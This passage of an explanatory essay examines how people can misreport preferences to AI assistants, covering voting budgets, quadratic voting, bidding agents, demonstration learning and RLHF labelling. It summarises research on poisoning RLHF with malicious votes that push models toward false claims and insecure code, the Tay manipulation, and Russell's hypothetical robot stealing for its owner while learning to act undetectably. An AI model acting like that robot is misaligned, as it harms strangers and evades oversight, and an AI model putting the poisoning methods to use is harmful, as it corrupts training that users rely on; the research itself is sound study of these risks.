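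The corrected limit is the smallest possible number of lies multiplied by one less than the number of kinds of preference. With three kinds, the limit is twice the smallest possible number, and with the four kinds in the voting example, it is three times that number. The share of lies still goes to zero as the number of decisions grows, so the rest of the theorem holds.

### What a budget can't measure

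Linking only compares how much different decisions matter to the same person, so the assistant never has to compare Ana's units with Chloe's. The drawback, as with normalisation, is that someone who cares more about everything gets no extra weight. If Chloe's stakes were 6 and 12 and Ana's were 1 and 2, both would still have the same number of strong claims.

The theorem allows different people to have different distributions, so an assistant that already knew about Chloe's larger stakes could take them into account. It couldn't find out by asking her, because anyone might exaggerate their stakes to get a bigger budget. Engelmann and Grimm (2008) make this point in *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences* with the example of two parties in coalition talks, each of which could claim to care deeply about almost everything to get a bigger budget.

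The theorem also assumes that a person's stake in one decision reveals nothing about their stake in the next. That doesn't hold for broken heating. If Chloe's radiator fails in November, she will probably have just as much at stake in December and January, and two strong claims won't cover all three months. Jackson and Sonnenschein extend the result to decisions spread over time, but only if people are patient. Someone who expects to move out in March has no reason to save a claim for April.

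### Testing a budget in the laboratory

Engelmann and Grimm tested linking with volunteers at Royal Holloway, University of London. Two players always disagreed about which version of a joint project to carry out. In each of 40 rounds, the computer gave each player a strong or a weak preference with equal probability. Both players then reported a strength, the stronger report won, and a coin toss settled ties. The winner earned 60 pence if their actual preference was strong and 30 pence if it was weak, and the loser earned nothing.

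In one version of the game, 24 people met a random partner each round and could report whatever they liked. Another 24 also met random partners but could report "strong" at most 20 times. Engelmann and Grimm also tried arrangements without a formal budget in which people might learn to be honest. They scored efficiency so that it would be 100 per cent if everybody were honest and 50 per cent if everybody always claimed a strong preference.

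| | Weak preferences reported honestly | Strong preferences reported honestly | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random partners, no budget | 7.0% | 97.2% | 52.4% |
| Random partners, budget of 20 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| Same partner throughout | 11.6% | 97.9% | 55.0% |
| Same partner, true preferences visible afterwards | 5.6% | 98.8% | 52.4% |
| Same partner, four projects per round | 19.1% | 92.4% | 56.6% |
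| Group of four, random partners | 12.8% | 98.2% | 55.9% |
| Group of four, players choose partners | 30.9% | 93.8% | 62.1% |

Without a budget, half of the players claimed a strong preference in every round. With a budget, most reports were honest, although only 4 of the 24 players were honest whenever the budget allowed it. Some understated strong preferences early because they feared running out.

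Playing repeatedly with the same person barely helped, which is discouraging for three housemates who hope to manage without rules. Even letting partners see each other's true preferences after each round didn't help. Some players seem to have given up on honesty for good after catching their partner in a single lie, and some overestimated their own honesty while underestimating other people's. Choosing partners worked better than the other informal arrangements, but housemates who share one assistant can't switch to other partners for their household decisions.

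The budget's advantage is large, but the two main versions had only three independent groups each, so the statistical test could at best have shown significance at the 10 per cent level. The financial stakes were modest, since complete honesty would have raised average earnings by about 17 per cent over constant exaggeration. The experiment was also designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, with the computer drawing every preference independently and everybody knowing the odds. It therefore shows that people can use a suitable budget sensibly, but not how an assistant would set one for preferences it hadn't created.

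### Storable votes and quadratic voting

The economist Alessandra Casella's storable votes need less information. Each person gets one new vote per decision and can use it or save it, so Chloe could save her votes on a few decisions she barely cares about and cast several for her heating. *Linking Decisions and Storable Votes* (Costa, 2010) reports that storable votes always give higher expected welfare than ordinary voting when there are two voters. In larger groups, they do so if there are enough voters, preferences aren't too polarised, or the series of decisions is long enough.

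Storable votes let people accumulate votes freely, whereas Jackson and Sonnenschein in effect give each person a fixed set of stronger and weaker votes and require them to use one per decision. A fixed set makes a good strategy easier to work out, but it requires knowing how often people feel strongly. In experiments that Engelmann and Grimm review, people using storable votes came very close to the efficiency that theory predicts, even though the best strategy is hard to calculate.

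Quadratic voting makes each additional vote on the same decision more expensive. Casting *v* votes costs

*v*² credits,

so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and six cost 36. Suppose each vote raises a housemate's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and a credit is worth 0.05 units to each of them. A vote is then worth 0.1 units to Ana. Her first costs 0.05 and her second would cost another 0.15, so she stops at one, and so does Ben. A vote is worth 0.6 to Chloe. Her sixth costs her 11 credits, or 0.55 units, and a seventh would cost 0.65, so she stops at six. The heating wins by 6 to 2, the same numbers as their true preferences. If every vote cost a flat 1 credit, Ana would gain from each one she bought and would keep buying until her credits ran out.

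The match depends on everyone believing that each vote is equally likely to change the result. In a house of three, if Ana and Ben guess that Chloe will buy six votes, they could agree to buy four each. X would win 8 to 6, and Ana and Ben would each spend 0.8 units to gain 1. False identities also help, because ten votes cost 100 credits from one account but only 50 when split evenly between two.

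In 2019, Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to rank bills competing for limited state money. Each member had 100 tokens. The vote tested whether working politicians could use the method, but it couldn't test whether they reported their preferences honestly, because nobody had an independent measure of how much each member cared about each bill.

### Credits for assistants that bid

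If the credits can only be used to influence the assistant's decisions, a rich housemate has no advantage over a poor one. Economists call such credits an artificial currency. *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) defines a strict version, in which each person gets a fixed budget before learning what they want and spreads it across the items on offer. They can't trade or transfer any of it, or save it for a month when they need it more. How they spread it reveals only their priorities among the items available now.

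Elokda and colleagues let people save the tokens they bid with. In their main example, drivers use "karma" tokens to bid for a highway's fast lanes each day. The highest bidders get in and hand over tokens, which the system shares out among all the users at the end of the day. A driver who isn't in a hurry gains by staying out of the fast lanes, because she will have more tokens on the day she is late for a flight. In many such settings, equilibrium bidding maximises the product of people's long-run benefits, much as Nash's bargaining rule does, so it also needs no common scale for comparing those benefits.

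Fast lanes are easier to share out than a kitchen, because only one car can use each space. When several people benefit from the same thing, charging for claims tempts them to understate how much they want it. Ana might pretend not to care about the kitchen so that Ben spends his credits on it and she saves hers. Onyeze and colleagues study this problem for goods such as telescope data, which many research groups can use at once but the provider can withhold from some.

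In their model, AI agents bid for people over many rounds. Each agent bids its user's true value divided by a fixed number, which it chooses so that the credits last until the end. If Ana's values were all ten times larger, her agent would divide by a number ten times larger and make the same bids. The designer doesn't need to know how often people feel strongly, which removes one of the hardest requirements of Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism. When the underlying payment rule is truthful, there is an equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than a negligible amount per round by bidding differently.

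Onyeze and colleagues judge the result by whether any group could use its own share of the budget to get something that all its members prefer. In the equilibrium they study, the shortfall from that standard is at most

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*

for *n* people, plus a small error that shrinks over time. That is about 0.83 for three people and 6.5 for a thousand, where 0 would be perfect. A simpler rule that charges people in proportion to their bids brings the shortfall close to 0, but only if the agents can do nothing except scale their bids, since the rule otherwise invites free-riding. Other equilibria also exist. If the other agents spend heavily and run out early, an agent may do best to spend early too.

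*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for personal assistants. Each user's assistant would start with the same amount of virtual currency and bid for shared resources according to how much its user wants them. If two users want the same holiday apartment, one assistant could give way in exchange for currency, then spend it on something its user cares about more. The proposal builds on Dworkin's idea of a fair auction, after which nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own.

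Equal budgets don't guarantee equal influence, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. A more capable assistant may bid more effectively with the same budget, and people without an assistant can't bid. But software could do the budgeting that worried some of Engelmann and Grimm's players.

*Credit Fairness* (2026) reviews research on people who contribute to a shared pool of resources and draw from it over many rounds. For one version of that problem, Freeman and colleagues proved that no rule can be both efficient and strategyproof if it must allocate resources before people's later needs are known.

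### Households, workplaces and public services

An assistant may make thousands of decisions, but a budget works well for Ana only if many of them affect her. With twelve repairs a year and a fifty-fifty chance of caring strongly about each, about 11 per cent of her claims would have to be false. The household could add smaller decisions about meals, music and cleaning, but then it would have to decide how many strong claims about dinner equal one about heating. Choices that come up only once, such as whether to get a dog, don't fit a budget.

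Workplaces come closer to meeting the conditions. Staff repeatedly compete for meeting rooms, holiday dates and computing time, the employer can enforce a limit, and each account belongs to a known person. Deadlines are the main difficulty, because they make many requests urgent in the same week. Employees who are about to leave could also use all their remaining claims at once.

A manager could use past records to estimate how often people really have urgent requests. But if staff know this year's requests will determine next year's budgets, they have a reason to call everything urgent now. A budget based on the average for everyone doing the same job would weaken that incentive, since one person can barely move the average, but someone with an unusually demanding role would get the same budget as everyone else.

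Budgets may suit a public assistant least, even though it makes the most decisions. It could handle a million requests a year and still deal with each resident only twice, so most people would have almost nothing to trade off. A heatwave would make thousands of requests urgent at the same time. Some residents, such as people with serious disabilities, also have more at stake in nearly every decision, and equal budgets hide that difference. A city could give them larger budgets after a medical assessment, but it would then be relying on the assessment to find out how much they need.

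## Learning preferences from conduct and feedback

A city that gives some residents larger budgets has to find out who needs them, and asking people invites exaggeration. A capable assistant might be able to learn what people care about from their behavior instead. If Chloe sleeps on the living-room sofa every cold night and buys a portable heater with her own money, the assistant can infer that the heating matters to her. It can also infer that Ana doesn't care much about repainting the shabby kitchen, whatever number she reports, if she cooks there happily every evening.

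*UPSHIFT* (2026), which describes a way to tailor a language model to one user, gives the reasoning for this view. Nobody else can observe how satisfied a user is with a response, but what the user does next is indirect evidence of it. Someone who corrects the model is, on average, trying to get a response they will like better. The evidence is imperfect because a follow-up message may only continue the task, and because people's goals change.

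A single user benefits from making her corrections informative. In a shared house, Ana's behaviour also affects what the assistant does for Chloe, so Ana may behave differently once she knows the assistant is observing her. Researchers have identified what can go wrong when a machine learns from demonstrations, in which people perform a task, and from feedback, in which they judge its outputs.

### Acting out a stronger preference

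Fickinger and colleagues used their multi-principal assistance game to study demonstrations. In the version they analyse most closely, each person performs a task once. The robot watches everyone, estimates what they want and then performs the task itself.

When a robot learns preferences from people's behavior, that behavior serves as a vote, so Gibbard's theorem about rules that use chance applies. A robot that never rewards people for misrepresenting their preferences through their behavior is limited to the same unattractive lotteries.

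Fickinger and colleagues then worked out how someone could mislead a widely used family of learning methods. These methods describe each performance by its features, such as the minutes spent in each room, and look for the reward function that makes everyone's behaviour most likely. Under that reward function, the features of the robot's own behaviour match, on average, the mean of the features people showed. A person can therefore steer the robot by shifting the mean. In a group of *N* people, her best performance has features as close as possible to

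*N* × the features she wants from the robot − the sum of the others' features.

Suppose the assistant watches each housemate clean for an hour, then divides each hour of its own cleaning in the same way as their average. Ana would like it to spend 40 minutes on the kitchen, Ben 30 and Chloe 20. If they all clean the way they want the assistant to, it spends 30 minutes there. To raise the average to 40, Ana would have to spend 3 × 40 − (30 + 20) = 70 minutes in the kitchen. She has only an hour, so she spends all 60 minutes there, which raises the assistant's time to 110 ÷ 3, or about 36.7 minutes. Chloe used the same formula when she told the averaging thermostat that she wanted 37 degrees.

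Some researchers have hoped that the computation needed to find a successful lie would deter people from manipulating a system, but Ana can find hers efficiently. She needs the performance that minimises the squared distance from her target, and the main restriction is that she must start each step where the previous one left her. This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, so the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the task. In a simulation on a small grid, Fickinger and colleagues found the best performance very quickly. But Ana has to know or guess what the others will demonstrate, because their features appear in the formula.

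Whether someone benefits from behaving strategically also depends on what the other people value. In an earlier version of the work, Fickinger and colleagues simulated a person who valued two features of a grid almost equally and didn't care about a third. She did best by behaving naturally when the other person valued only one of the features she liked, but by following a path she would never have chosen alone when the other person valued only the third feature.

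### Microsoft's Tay

Fickinger and colleagues give the real example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and designed to learn conversation from tweets. Within 24 hours, a group of pranksters had trained it to include racist comments in its replies.

Fickinger and colleagues see several faults in the design of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The people training Tay knew that it was learning from them. Microsoft wanted a bot that talked like a normal person, but users mainly wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted more offensive entertainment than other users did. The pranksters got it by sending messages that were extremely racist, and by sending a great many. Fickinger and colleagues treat the extreme messages as exaggeration, because an extreme input pulls a compromise further than a moderate one.

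Tay shows that people will deliberately steer a system that learns from them. It is weaker evidence of exaggeration, since nobody measured what the pranksters wanted. If they wanted Tay to be as offensive as possible, their messages represented their preferences accurately. Sending many messages could also have given them a lot of influence, even if each message had been mild.

### Demonstrations with consequences

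The remedy that Fickinger and colleagues propose relies on the fact that people often have to live with what they demonstrate. If Ana spends her whole hour in the kitchen, she doesn't clean the hall, which she also uses. She therefore chooses the performance that maximises

*β* × her reward from her own performance + her expected reward from the robot's.

The number *β* is how much the direct consequences matter relative to those of the robot's later behaviour. Fickinger and colleagues call a mechanism *collegial* when people earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own actions.

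If all rewards are whole numbers from 0 to *M*, they state that nobody can gain from an act under any mechanism once

*β* > *M*.

Suppose the person and the robot each take one action, *M* is 10 and *β* is 11. If Ana chooses anything but her favourite action, she loses at least 1 × 11, and the robot can't give her more than 10 in return. If rewards don't have to be whole numbers, the condition becomes *β* > *M* ÷ *γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and their next best. With a gap of 0.5, *β* would have to be above 20. In a longer task, *M* has to cover everything the robot's whole performance could be worth, because one false step by Ana, even one that loses her little, might change every step the robot takes.

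Even a much smaller *β* helps. Fickinger and colleagues consider three voters who choose among three options by plurality, with ties broken at random. Each voter's utilities add up to 1. Suppose Ana values the kitchen (X) at 0.5, the bicycle rack (W) at 0.4 and the heating (Y) at 0.1. She can gain by lying only when one of the others votes for W and the other for Y. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth ⅓ to her on average, so she lies and votes for W, which then wins and is worth 0.4 to her.

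Now suppose that voting for something means doing it, and that *β* is 1. Honesty gives her 0.5 from her own action and ⅓ from the group's choice, a total of 0.83. Pretending to prefer W gives her 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she stays honest. Across all possible utilities, the share that a person could gain by misrepresenting falls from 1/3 to 1/9. (The earlier version says that demonstrating removes 1/9 of the possibilities, but the drop from 1/3 to 1/9 is 2/9.) Extending the calculation to other values of *β* gives a share of

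1 ÷ (3 × (1 + 2*β*)).

At *β* = 10 this is about 1.6 per cent. It never reaches zero, because someone who is almost indifferent between her two favourites loses almost nothing by acting as if she preferred the wrong one. In the grid simulation, the strategic person had an incentive to be honest only when *β* was above 100.

People also lose more by pretending when they have to do it repeatedly. In the earlier version, Fickinger and colleagues let people demonstrate many times before the robot makes one choice. If the robot counts only each person's most frequent action, Ana has to pretend at least half the time. She loses 0.1 each time she chooses W instead of X, and the robot's choice can't be worth more than 0.5 to her, so pretending isn't worthwhile if there are slightly more than ten demonstrations.

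### What honest behaviour leaves out

Once the consequences are large enough, everyone does what they like best. The robot then learns each person's favourite option but not how strongly they prefer it. Ana, who prefers the kitchen by 1 unit, appears to care as much as Chloe, who prefers the heating by 6.

Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that knowing people's favourites isn't enough. Suppose Ana values X at 0.6 and W at 0.4, while Chloe values Y at 0.6 and W at 0.4. W has the highest total, 0.8, but neither would ever demonstrate it. They propose sharing control, so that people choose actions in turn and the robot carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. People prefer to have good things sooner, so Ana picks her favourite first, then her second choice, and gradually reveals her whole ranking. The robot gives earlier choices more points, then picks an option at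 random, with probability proportional to its points.

The best possible total welfare is at most a constant times √(*M* log *M*) times the total this procedure achieves on average, where *M* is now the number of options. This worst-case guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. The analysis also assumes that each person's utilities add up to the same total, so Chloe's larger stakes disappear, as they did under normalisation.

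### When real life meets the condition

Daily life comes closest to the collegial condition when people do something often and for its own sake. A commuter who takes a slow road every morning to influence a navigation system loses time each day. In the shared house, suppose Ana loses 0.05 units each day she refuses to eat in the kitchen. Over 30 days she loses 1.5 units, more than the 1 unit she would gain from new paint. If the assistant decides after two weeks, she loses only 0.7 units, which is less than she would gain.

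Many signals, such as a complaint, a click or a thumbs-up, take almost no effort. The same act can also be a bigger sacrifice for one person than for another, for reasons unrelated to how much they care. If Ben usually eats at work, for example, he gives up little by boycotting the kitchen.

A more capable assistant may meet the condition less often. If it can run the house for a year after observing for only one evening, Ana gives up that evening to influence a year of decisions. Faster learning therefore lowers *β*. Collecting more demonstrations than the assistant needs would raise *β* again, but the housemates would wait longer for help.

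Fickinger and colleagues suggest that Tay would have been safe if it had learned from people's work accounts, because posting profanity there has consequences. But people also keep many sincere opinions out of their work messages, so an assistant trained on those messages would partly learn what employees think is safe to write.

### Feedback as a vote

Judging an output takes less effort than performing the task, and developers of language models rely heavily on these judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people typically compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that all the leading labs use RLHF.

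When a developer fits one reward model to comparisons made by many people, called labellers, the result is an impartial aggregator in which no labeller has the special weight of an owner. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes the aim as a reward function that adds up users' utilities. Whose utilities are included depends on who does the labelling, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors don't give society's preferences.

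A comparison records only which response someone prefers, but repeated comparisons can reveal intensity. The standard Bradley–Terry–Luce model assumes that people choose somewhat randomly and make fewer mistakes when they care more. If a person's utilities for two options are *u*(X) and *u*(Y), she picks X with probability

e^*u*(X) ÷ (e^*u*(X) + e^*u*(Y)).

By this formula, Ana, who prefers X by 1 unit, picks it about 73 per cent of the time, and Chloe, who prefers Y by 6 units, picks it about 99.8 per cent of the time. An assistant that kept each person's labels separate could estimate how strong these preferences are without asking for a number, as long as everyone is equally prone to random mistakes.

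Pooling the labels loses much of this information. Ana and Ben each choose X 73 per cent of the time and Chloe almost never does, so X gets 48.8 per cent of all choices and Y wins narrowly. Ana can make X win by picking it in 77 comparisons out of 100 instead of 73, which raises its share to slightly more than half. That exaggerates her preference from 1 unit to about 1.2, far less than the 5.1 she needed when the assistant added up reported numbers. Chloe can't counter this, because she already chooses Y almost every time. If people made no random mistakes, X would get two thirds of the choices without anyone lying.

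Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard reward models rank options by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give any score to any option. They note that labellers may gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count.

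Suppose the three housemates compare X, W, Y and a fourth option, removing the kitchen (Z), and always pick the one they prefer. From best to worst, Ana ranks them X, W, Y, Z; Ben ranks them W, X, Y, Z; and Chloe ranks them Y, W, X, Z. Each option appears in nine comparisons.

| | X | W | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins if everyone is honest | 6 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Wins if Ana claims X, Z, Y, W | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

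Ana gets her favourite, X, by pretending that she would rather lose the kitchen than have a bicycle rack. She has exaggerated her dislike of X's closest rival without praising X any more than before.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe an imaginary company whose chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who depend on the grant. If 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit from reading about the grant and 20 per cent gain 10, mentioning it gains 1.2 units per user on average but loses four out of five comparisons.

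Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited pooled comparisons don't always contain enough information to rank options by average utility, so a better training method can't always solve this problem with the same data. The reward model can still match that ranking in some cases, such as when disagreement is equally large and similarly distributed for every option. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that deferring to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

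Their own method has the reward model predict a range of scores for each response, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on a public dataset in which labellers judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. One version explained 89 and 77 per cent of the variation in scores when trained on the two parts separately, but only 53 per cent when trained on both together, because the combined data didn't show which standard each labeller had used. A drop like this could alert a developer to the low-income students, but it wouldn't reveal whether a labeller with unusual answers had a serious need or was exaggerating.

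### One labeller and an irrelevant feature

A developer could keep each person's labels separate, estimate everyone's utilities and add them up. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how strategic labellers could affect such methods. They assume that each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response, such as its accuracy or length, and that a strategic labeller answers every comparison as if she had different weights.

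In the paper's worst case, a single labeller ruins the result by pretending to care about something that matters to nobody. Suppose ten labellers each give accuracy a weight of 1, and the method allows weights of up to 10. Response A is accurate, while Response B is inaccurate but full of bullet points, which nobody cares about, and has a trace of humour worth 0.01 to an eleventh labeller. With honest labels, A wins by about 10 to 0.01. If the eleventh labeller consistently favours bullet points as strongly as the method allows, B's estimated total also comes to about 10, and the feature values in the exact construction put B slightly ahead. Total welfare then falls from about 10 to 0.01, and the eleventh labeller gains only 0.01.

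The lie works in this example because the honest labellers gave mild weights. If each of them had given accuracy a weight of 10, response A would have scored about 100 and the lie would have failed. So exaggeration does the most damage when one person uses the whole scale and everybody else uses a small part of it.

Maximising the lowest reward that any labeller gets doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeller raises her true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 by pretending that the chosen response is worth nothing to her.

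They then proved that any strategyproof method can do very badly. In the worst case, with *k* labellers, it achieves no more than

1/*k*

of the best possible welfare. With a hundred labellers, that is 1 per cent. The proof treats labellers as voters and responses as candidates, so that Gibbard's results apply. The few rules they allow can miss a compromise that everyone values almost as much as their favourite. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) sets aside the problem of estimating preferences from noisy labels and characterises strategyproof methods directly. Its main example is random dictatorship.

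### The pessimistic median

To do better than 1/*k*, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and tolerate a small incentive to lie. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights by finding those that make her labels most likely. (An MLE is a maximum likelihood estimate.)
2. Surround each estimate with a region of plausible weights, which is smaller when she has labelled more comparisons.
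3. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Judge each possible policy, or way of responding, by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy that does best.

They also assume that the system can adjust every feature independently, so that making responses more detailed, for example, never forces it to make them less polite. Given everyone's exact weights, the method would push each feature as far as possible in the direction given by the sign of the median weight, and this would make it strategyproof. Suppose Ana and Ben give detail a weight of +1 and Chloe gives it −6. The median is +1, so responses become as detailed as possible. They would be just as detailed if Ana claimed +50, and she has no reason to claim a negative weight.

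With real labels, estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. The most anyone can gain is proportional to

√(*d* ÷ *n*),

apart from logarithmic terms, where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons per labeller. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. The limit also depends on how well each labeller's comparisons cover all the policies that the system might adopt, including poor ones, because a lie could lead to any of them. Labellers can't tamper with this coverage, since the developer chooses what they compare.

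The remaining exaggeration does no harm under these assumptions. Suppose Ben likes detail only slightly, with a true weight of 0.1, but the plausible region runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so the method might treat him as disliking it. If he labels as if his weight were 1, the whole region becomes positive and the method correctly treats him as liking detail. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a labeller's best strategy never reverses the sign of a weight, and that inflating a weight in the right direction can't weaken their guarantee.

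According to that guarantee, the welfare lost compared with the best policy is at most proportional to

√(*d* ÷ *k*) + *k* × √(*d* ÷ *n*),

again leaving out logarithms and coverage. More labellers shrink the first term but enlarge the second. If their number doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, so the developer needs eight times as many comparisons in total.

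The first term also relies on the median labeller's weight approaching the average as the group grows, which happens when weights are spread symmetrically around the average. But in a large population where two thirds are like Ana and one third are like Chloe, the median stays at +1 while the average is −1.33, however many people take part. The method would keep making responses more detailed, although less detail would increase total welfare. The guarantee therefore fails when a minority has intense preferences, which is the kind of case where counting intensity matters most.

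Kleine Buening and colleagues prove these results but do not test the method on a language model. Real reward models are also more complicated than a weighted sum of known features.

### Paying labellers

Another approach uses payments to encourage honesty. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals for RLHF payment rules, often based on VCG. A company could deduct the VCG payment from a labeller's fee, so the labeller who promoted bullet points would lose far more than the 0.01 she gained. As in the house, though, VCG would be vulnerable to collusion and would give more influence to people for whom money matters less, among other problems. A business that wanted the model to favour its products might be willing to pay the charge. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments impractical in many real settings.

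They also describe a scheme by Hao and Duan that gives more influence over time to the labellers who prove most accurate. This makes sense when a label can be right or wrong, as with the answer to a sum, but preferences are harder to check. If a developer judged accuracy by agreement with other labellers, Chloe would gain influence by labelling like Ana and Ben, and the developer would learn even less about her bedroom.

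### Strategic feedback in practice

Developers often assume that feedback from many users will outweigh any one person's. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Hypnosis* by simulating a user who can only write prompts and vote responses up or down. They trained small open models on a mixture of ordinary feedback and votes meant to promote false claims or insecure code.

In multiple-choice tests about false financial news, the model chose the false answer 34 per cent of the time without malicious feedback and 73 per cent of the time with 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that malicious votes all push the model in one direction, while ordinary votes are mostly about other things and so don't cancel them.

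The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers about invented facts only 16 per cent of the time, although insecure code appeared in 60 per cent of answers after far fewer examples. The simulation also left out any safeguards commercial systems have. It shows that a determined minority can change a model's answers on a narrow subject, which is a different kind of manipulation from overstating a sincere preference.

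Broader damage seems to take many more bad labels. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted growing shares of the labels used to train reward models and found that the useful signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were wrong. Scores on the usual accuracy test barely changed, so a developer relying on it could miss the problem. In a separate experiment, Wu secretly swapped people's choices between two texts, and they failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps.

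Even honest labels can depend on what people believe about the system. For *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), 259 people compared videos of a self-driving car, and the final analysis included 46 people in each of three groups. Instructions that changed people's beliefs about the car's abilities also changed which videos they preferred. So a sudden change in someone's labels doesn't prove that she has started to exaggerate.

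Tay's users deliberately steered a deployed system. The other cases of manipulation in this section come from proofs and from simulations in which researchers wrote the misleading behaviour themselves, and the people in the swapping and driving experiments weren't trying to influence a model. To tell whether a real labeller is exaggerating, researchers would need to know what she wanted before she gave her feedback. Engelmann and Grimm knew this in their laboratory because a computer assigned the preferences, but a company that collects ratings from the public doesn't have that information.

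## Whether loyalty to an owner removes the incentive

A company that collects ratings from the public can't tell who is exaggerating. An assistant that serves only Ana avoids this problem because it never weighs her wants against Chloe's. Multiplying all her ratings by ten wouldn't change its choices. It only needs to know how her own options compare with one another, and she wants it to get that comparison right.

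If Ana alone controls the repair money for a month and her assistant picks whatever she rates highest, she gets her favourite option by being honest, and no lie can get her anything better. For risky choices, the assistant also needs to know how strongly she prefers each option, but exaggerating still doesn't help her. Say she values the kitchen (X) at 1, the bicycle rack (W) at 0.6 and the heating (Y) at 0, and the assistant can either order the rack or take a gamble with even odds of X and Y. The gamble is worth 0.5 to her. If she reports 0.3 for the rack, the assistant gambles and she loses 0.1 on average. As in the assistance game with one human, she does best when the assistant understands her.

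An assistant loyal only to its owner gives other people's claims no weight of their own. It multiplies Chloe's preference by zero, so she gains nothing by claiming 600 instead of 6.

But Chloe can still influence it through Ana's interests. Suppose Ana would lose 3 units if Chloe moved out, because the rent would go up. If the assistant thinks that painting the kitchen would make Chloe leave with probability *p*, then painting is worth

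1 − 3*p*

to Ana, while mending the heating is worth 0. The assistant gives way once *p* is above one third. It has to estimate how strongly Chloe feels in order to predict what she will do, so Chloe gains by seeming closer to leaving than she is. Her bluff has a limit, though. The assistant won't give up more than her departure would cost Ana, and a housemate whom Ana would happily see go gets nothing.

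Loyalty also works less neatly when the owner is an organisation. A company's assistant may want only what the company wants, but the sales and engineering departments still have to tell it whose project matters more, and each can exaggerate. (If the developer trained the assistant on many people's pooled feedback, their exaggerations may also have shaped it before its owner ever used it.)

### Russell's objections and Hanson's reply

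Russell objects to loyal machines because of what they would do to everyone else. In passages that Hanson quotes in *Russell’s Human Compatible*, Russell imagines that Harriet doesn't care about other people, so her robot Robbie steals from online bank accounts to make her richer. Russell argues that holding Harriet strictly liable wouldn't stop this, because Robbie would just learn to act undetectably. Robbie would also do many legal but antisocial things, such as cutting in line at the checkout whenever he could. People mostly don't exploit such loopholes, either because they roughly understand the moral principles behind the rules or because they aren't ingenious enough to find them. A loyal robot would lack that moral restraint, and a very capable one would also be ingenious enough to find the loopholes.

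As a compromise, Russell proposes giving Robbie some extra loyalty to Harriet, and he suggests that society may have to compensate her when it wants Robbie to help others.

Hanson replies that this compromise has the same fault, because any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal for her. A calculation supports this claim. If Harriet's welfare has a weight of 2 and everyone else's has a weight of 1, taking $10 from a stranger who needs the money as much as she does adds 20 to Robbie's total and subtracts only 10. Robbie will leave the money alone only if the stranger would lose at least twice as much welfare as Harriet would gain. To stop him from stealing, a designer needs a rule against theft, whatever the weights are.

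Hanson also argues that other people's robots would police Robbie. If almost everyone has an advanced robot, the robots can coordinate to discourage violations, and Hanson expects no more cheating than we get from clever human servants. He thinks Russell seems to imagine a world where only Harriet has such a robot.

This is a better answer to queue-jumping than to exaggeration. Everyone in a shop can see Robbie push in. If Ana's assistant says that she can't bear the kitchen walls for another month, Chloe's assistant can check this only against Ana's behaviour, which she can adjust. It could keep a record of Ana's claims and become sceptical if she reports a new emergency every month. But the record would show only that she makes many strong claims, and these could be true, since some people do have a run of bad luck.

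### One AI for each person

If everyone has a loyal assistant, the assistants still have to settle their owners' disagreements. A 2010 proposal treats this as an advantage. It concerns an AI powerful enough to shape the future for a whole group, and it aims to avoid comparing people's utilities. The designers build one AI per person instead of a single AI that averages everyone's utility functions. At a fixed date, they will pick one at random and put it in charge. Until then, the AIs negotiate, and the designers help enforce any agreement the AIs reach.

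Without an agreement, the result is a random dictatorship, so each person has the same chance of getting their way. The AIs can then look for an outcome they all prefer to this lottery. If they find one and bind themselves to it, the designers' choice of AI no longer matters.

The lottery alone gives nobody a reason to lie, but the negotiation does. A critic of the proposal pointed out that a person whose ideal amount of some good is 6 could program their AI to want 12. The AI could then come down to 6 in return for concessions on something else.

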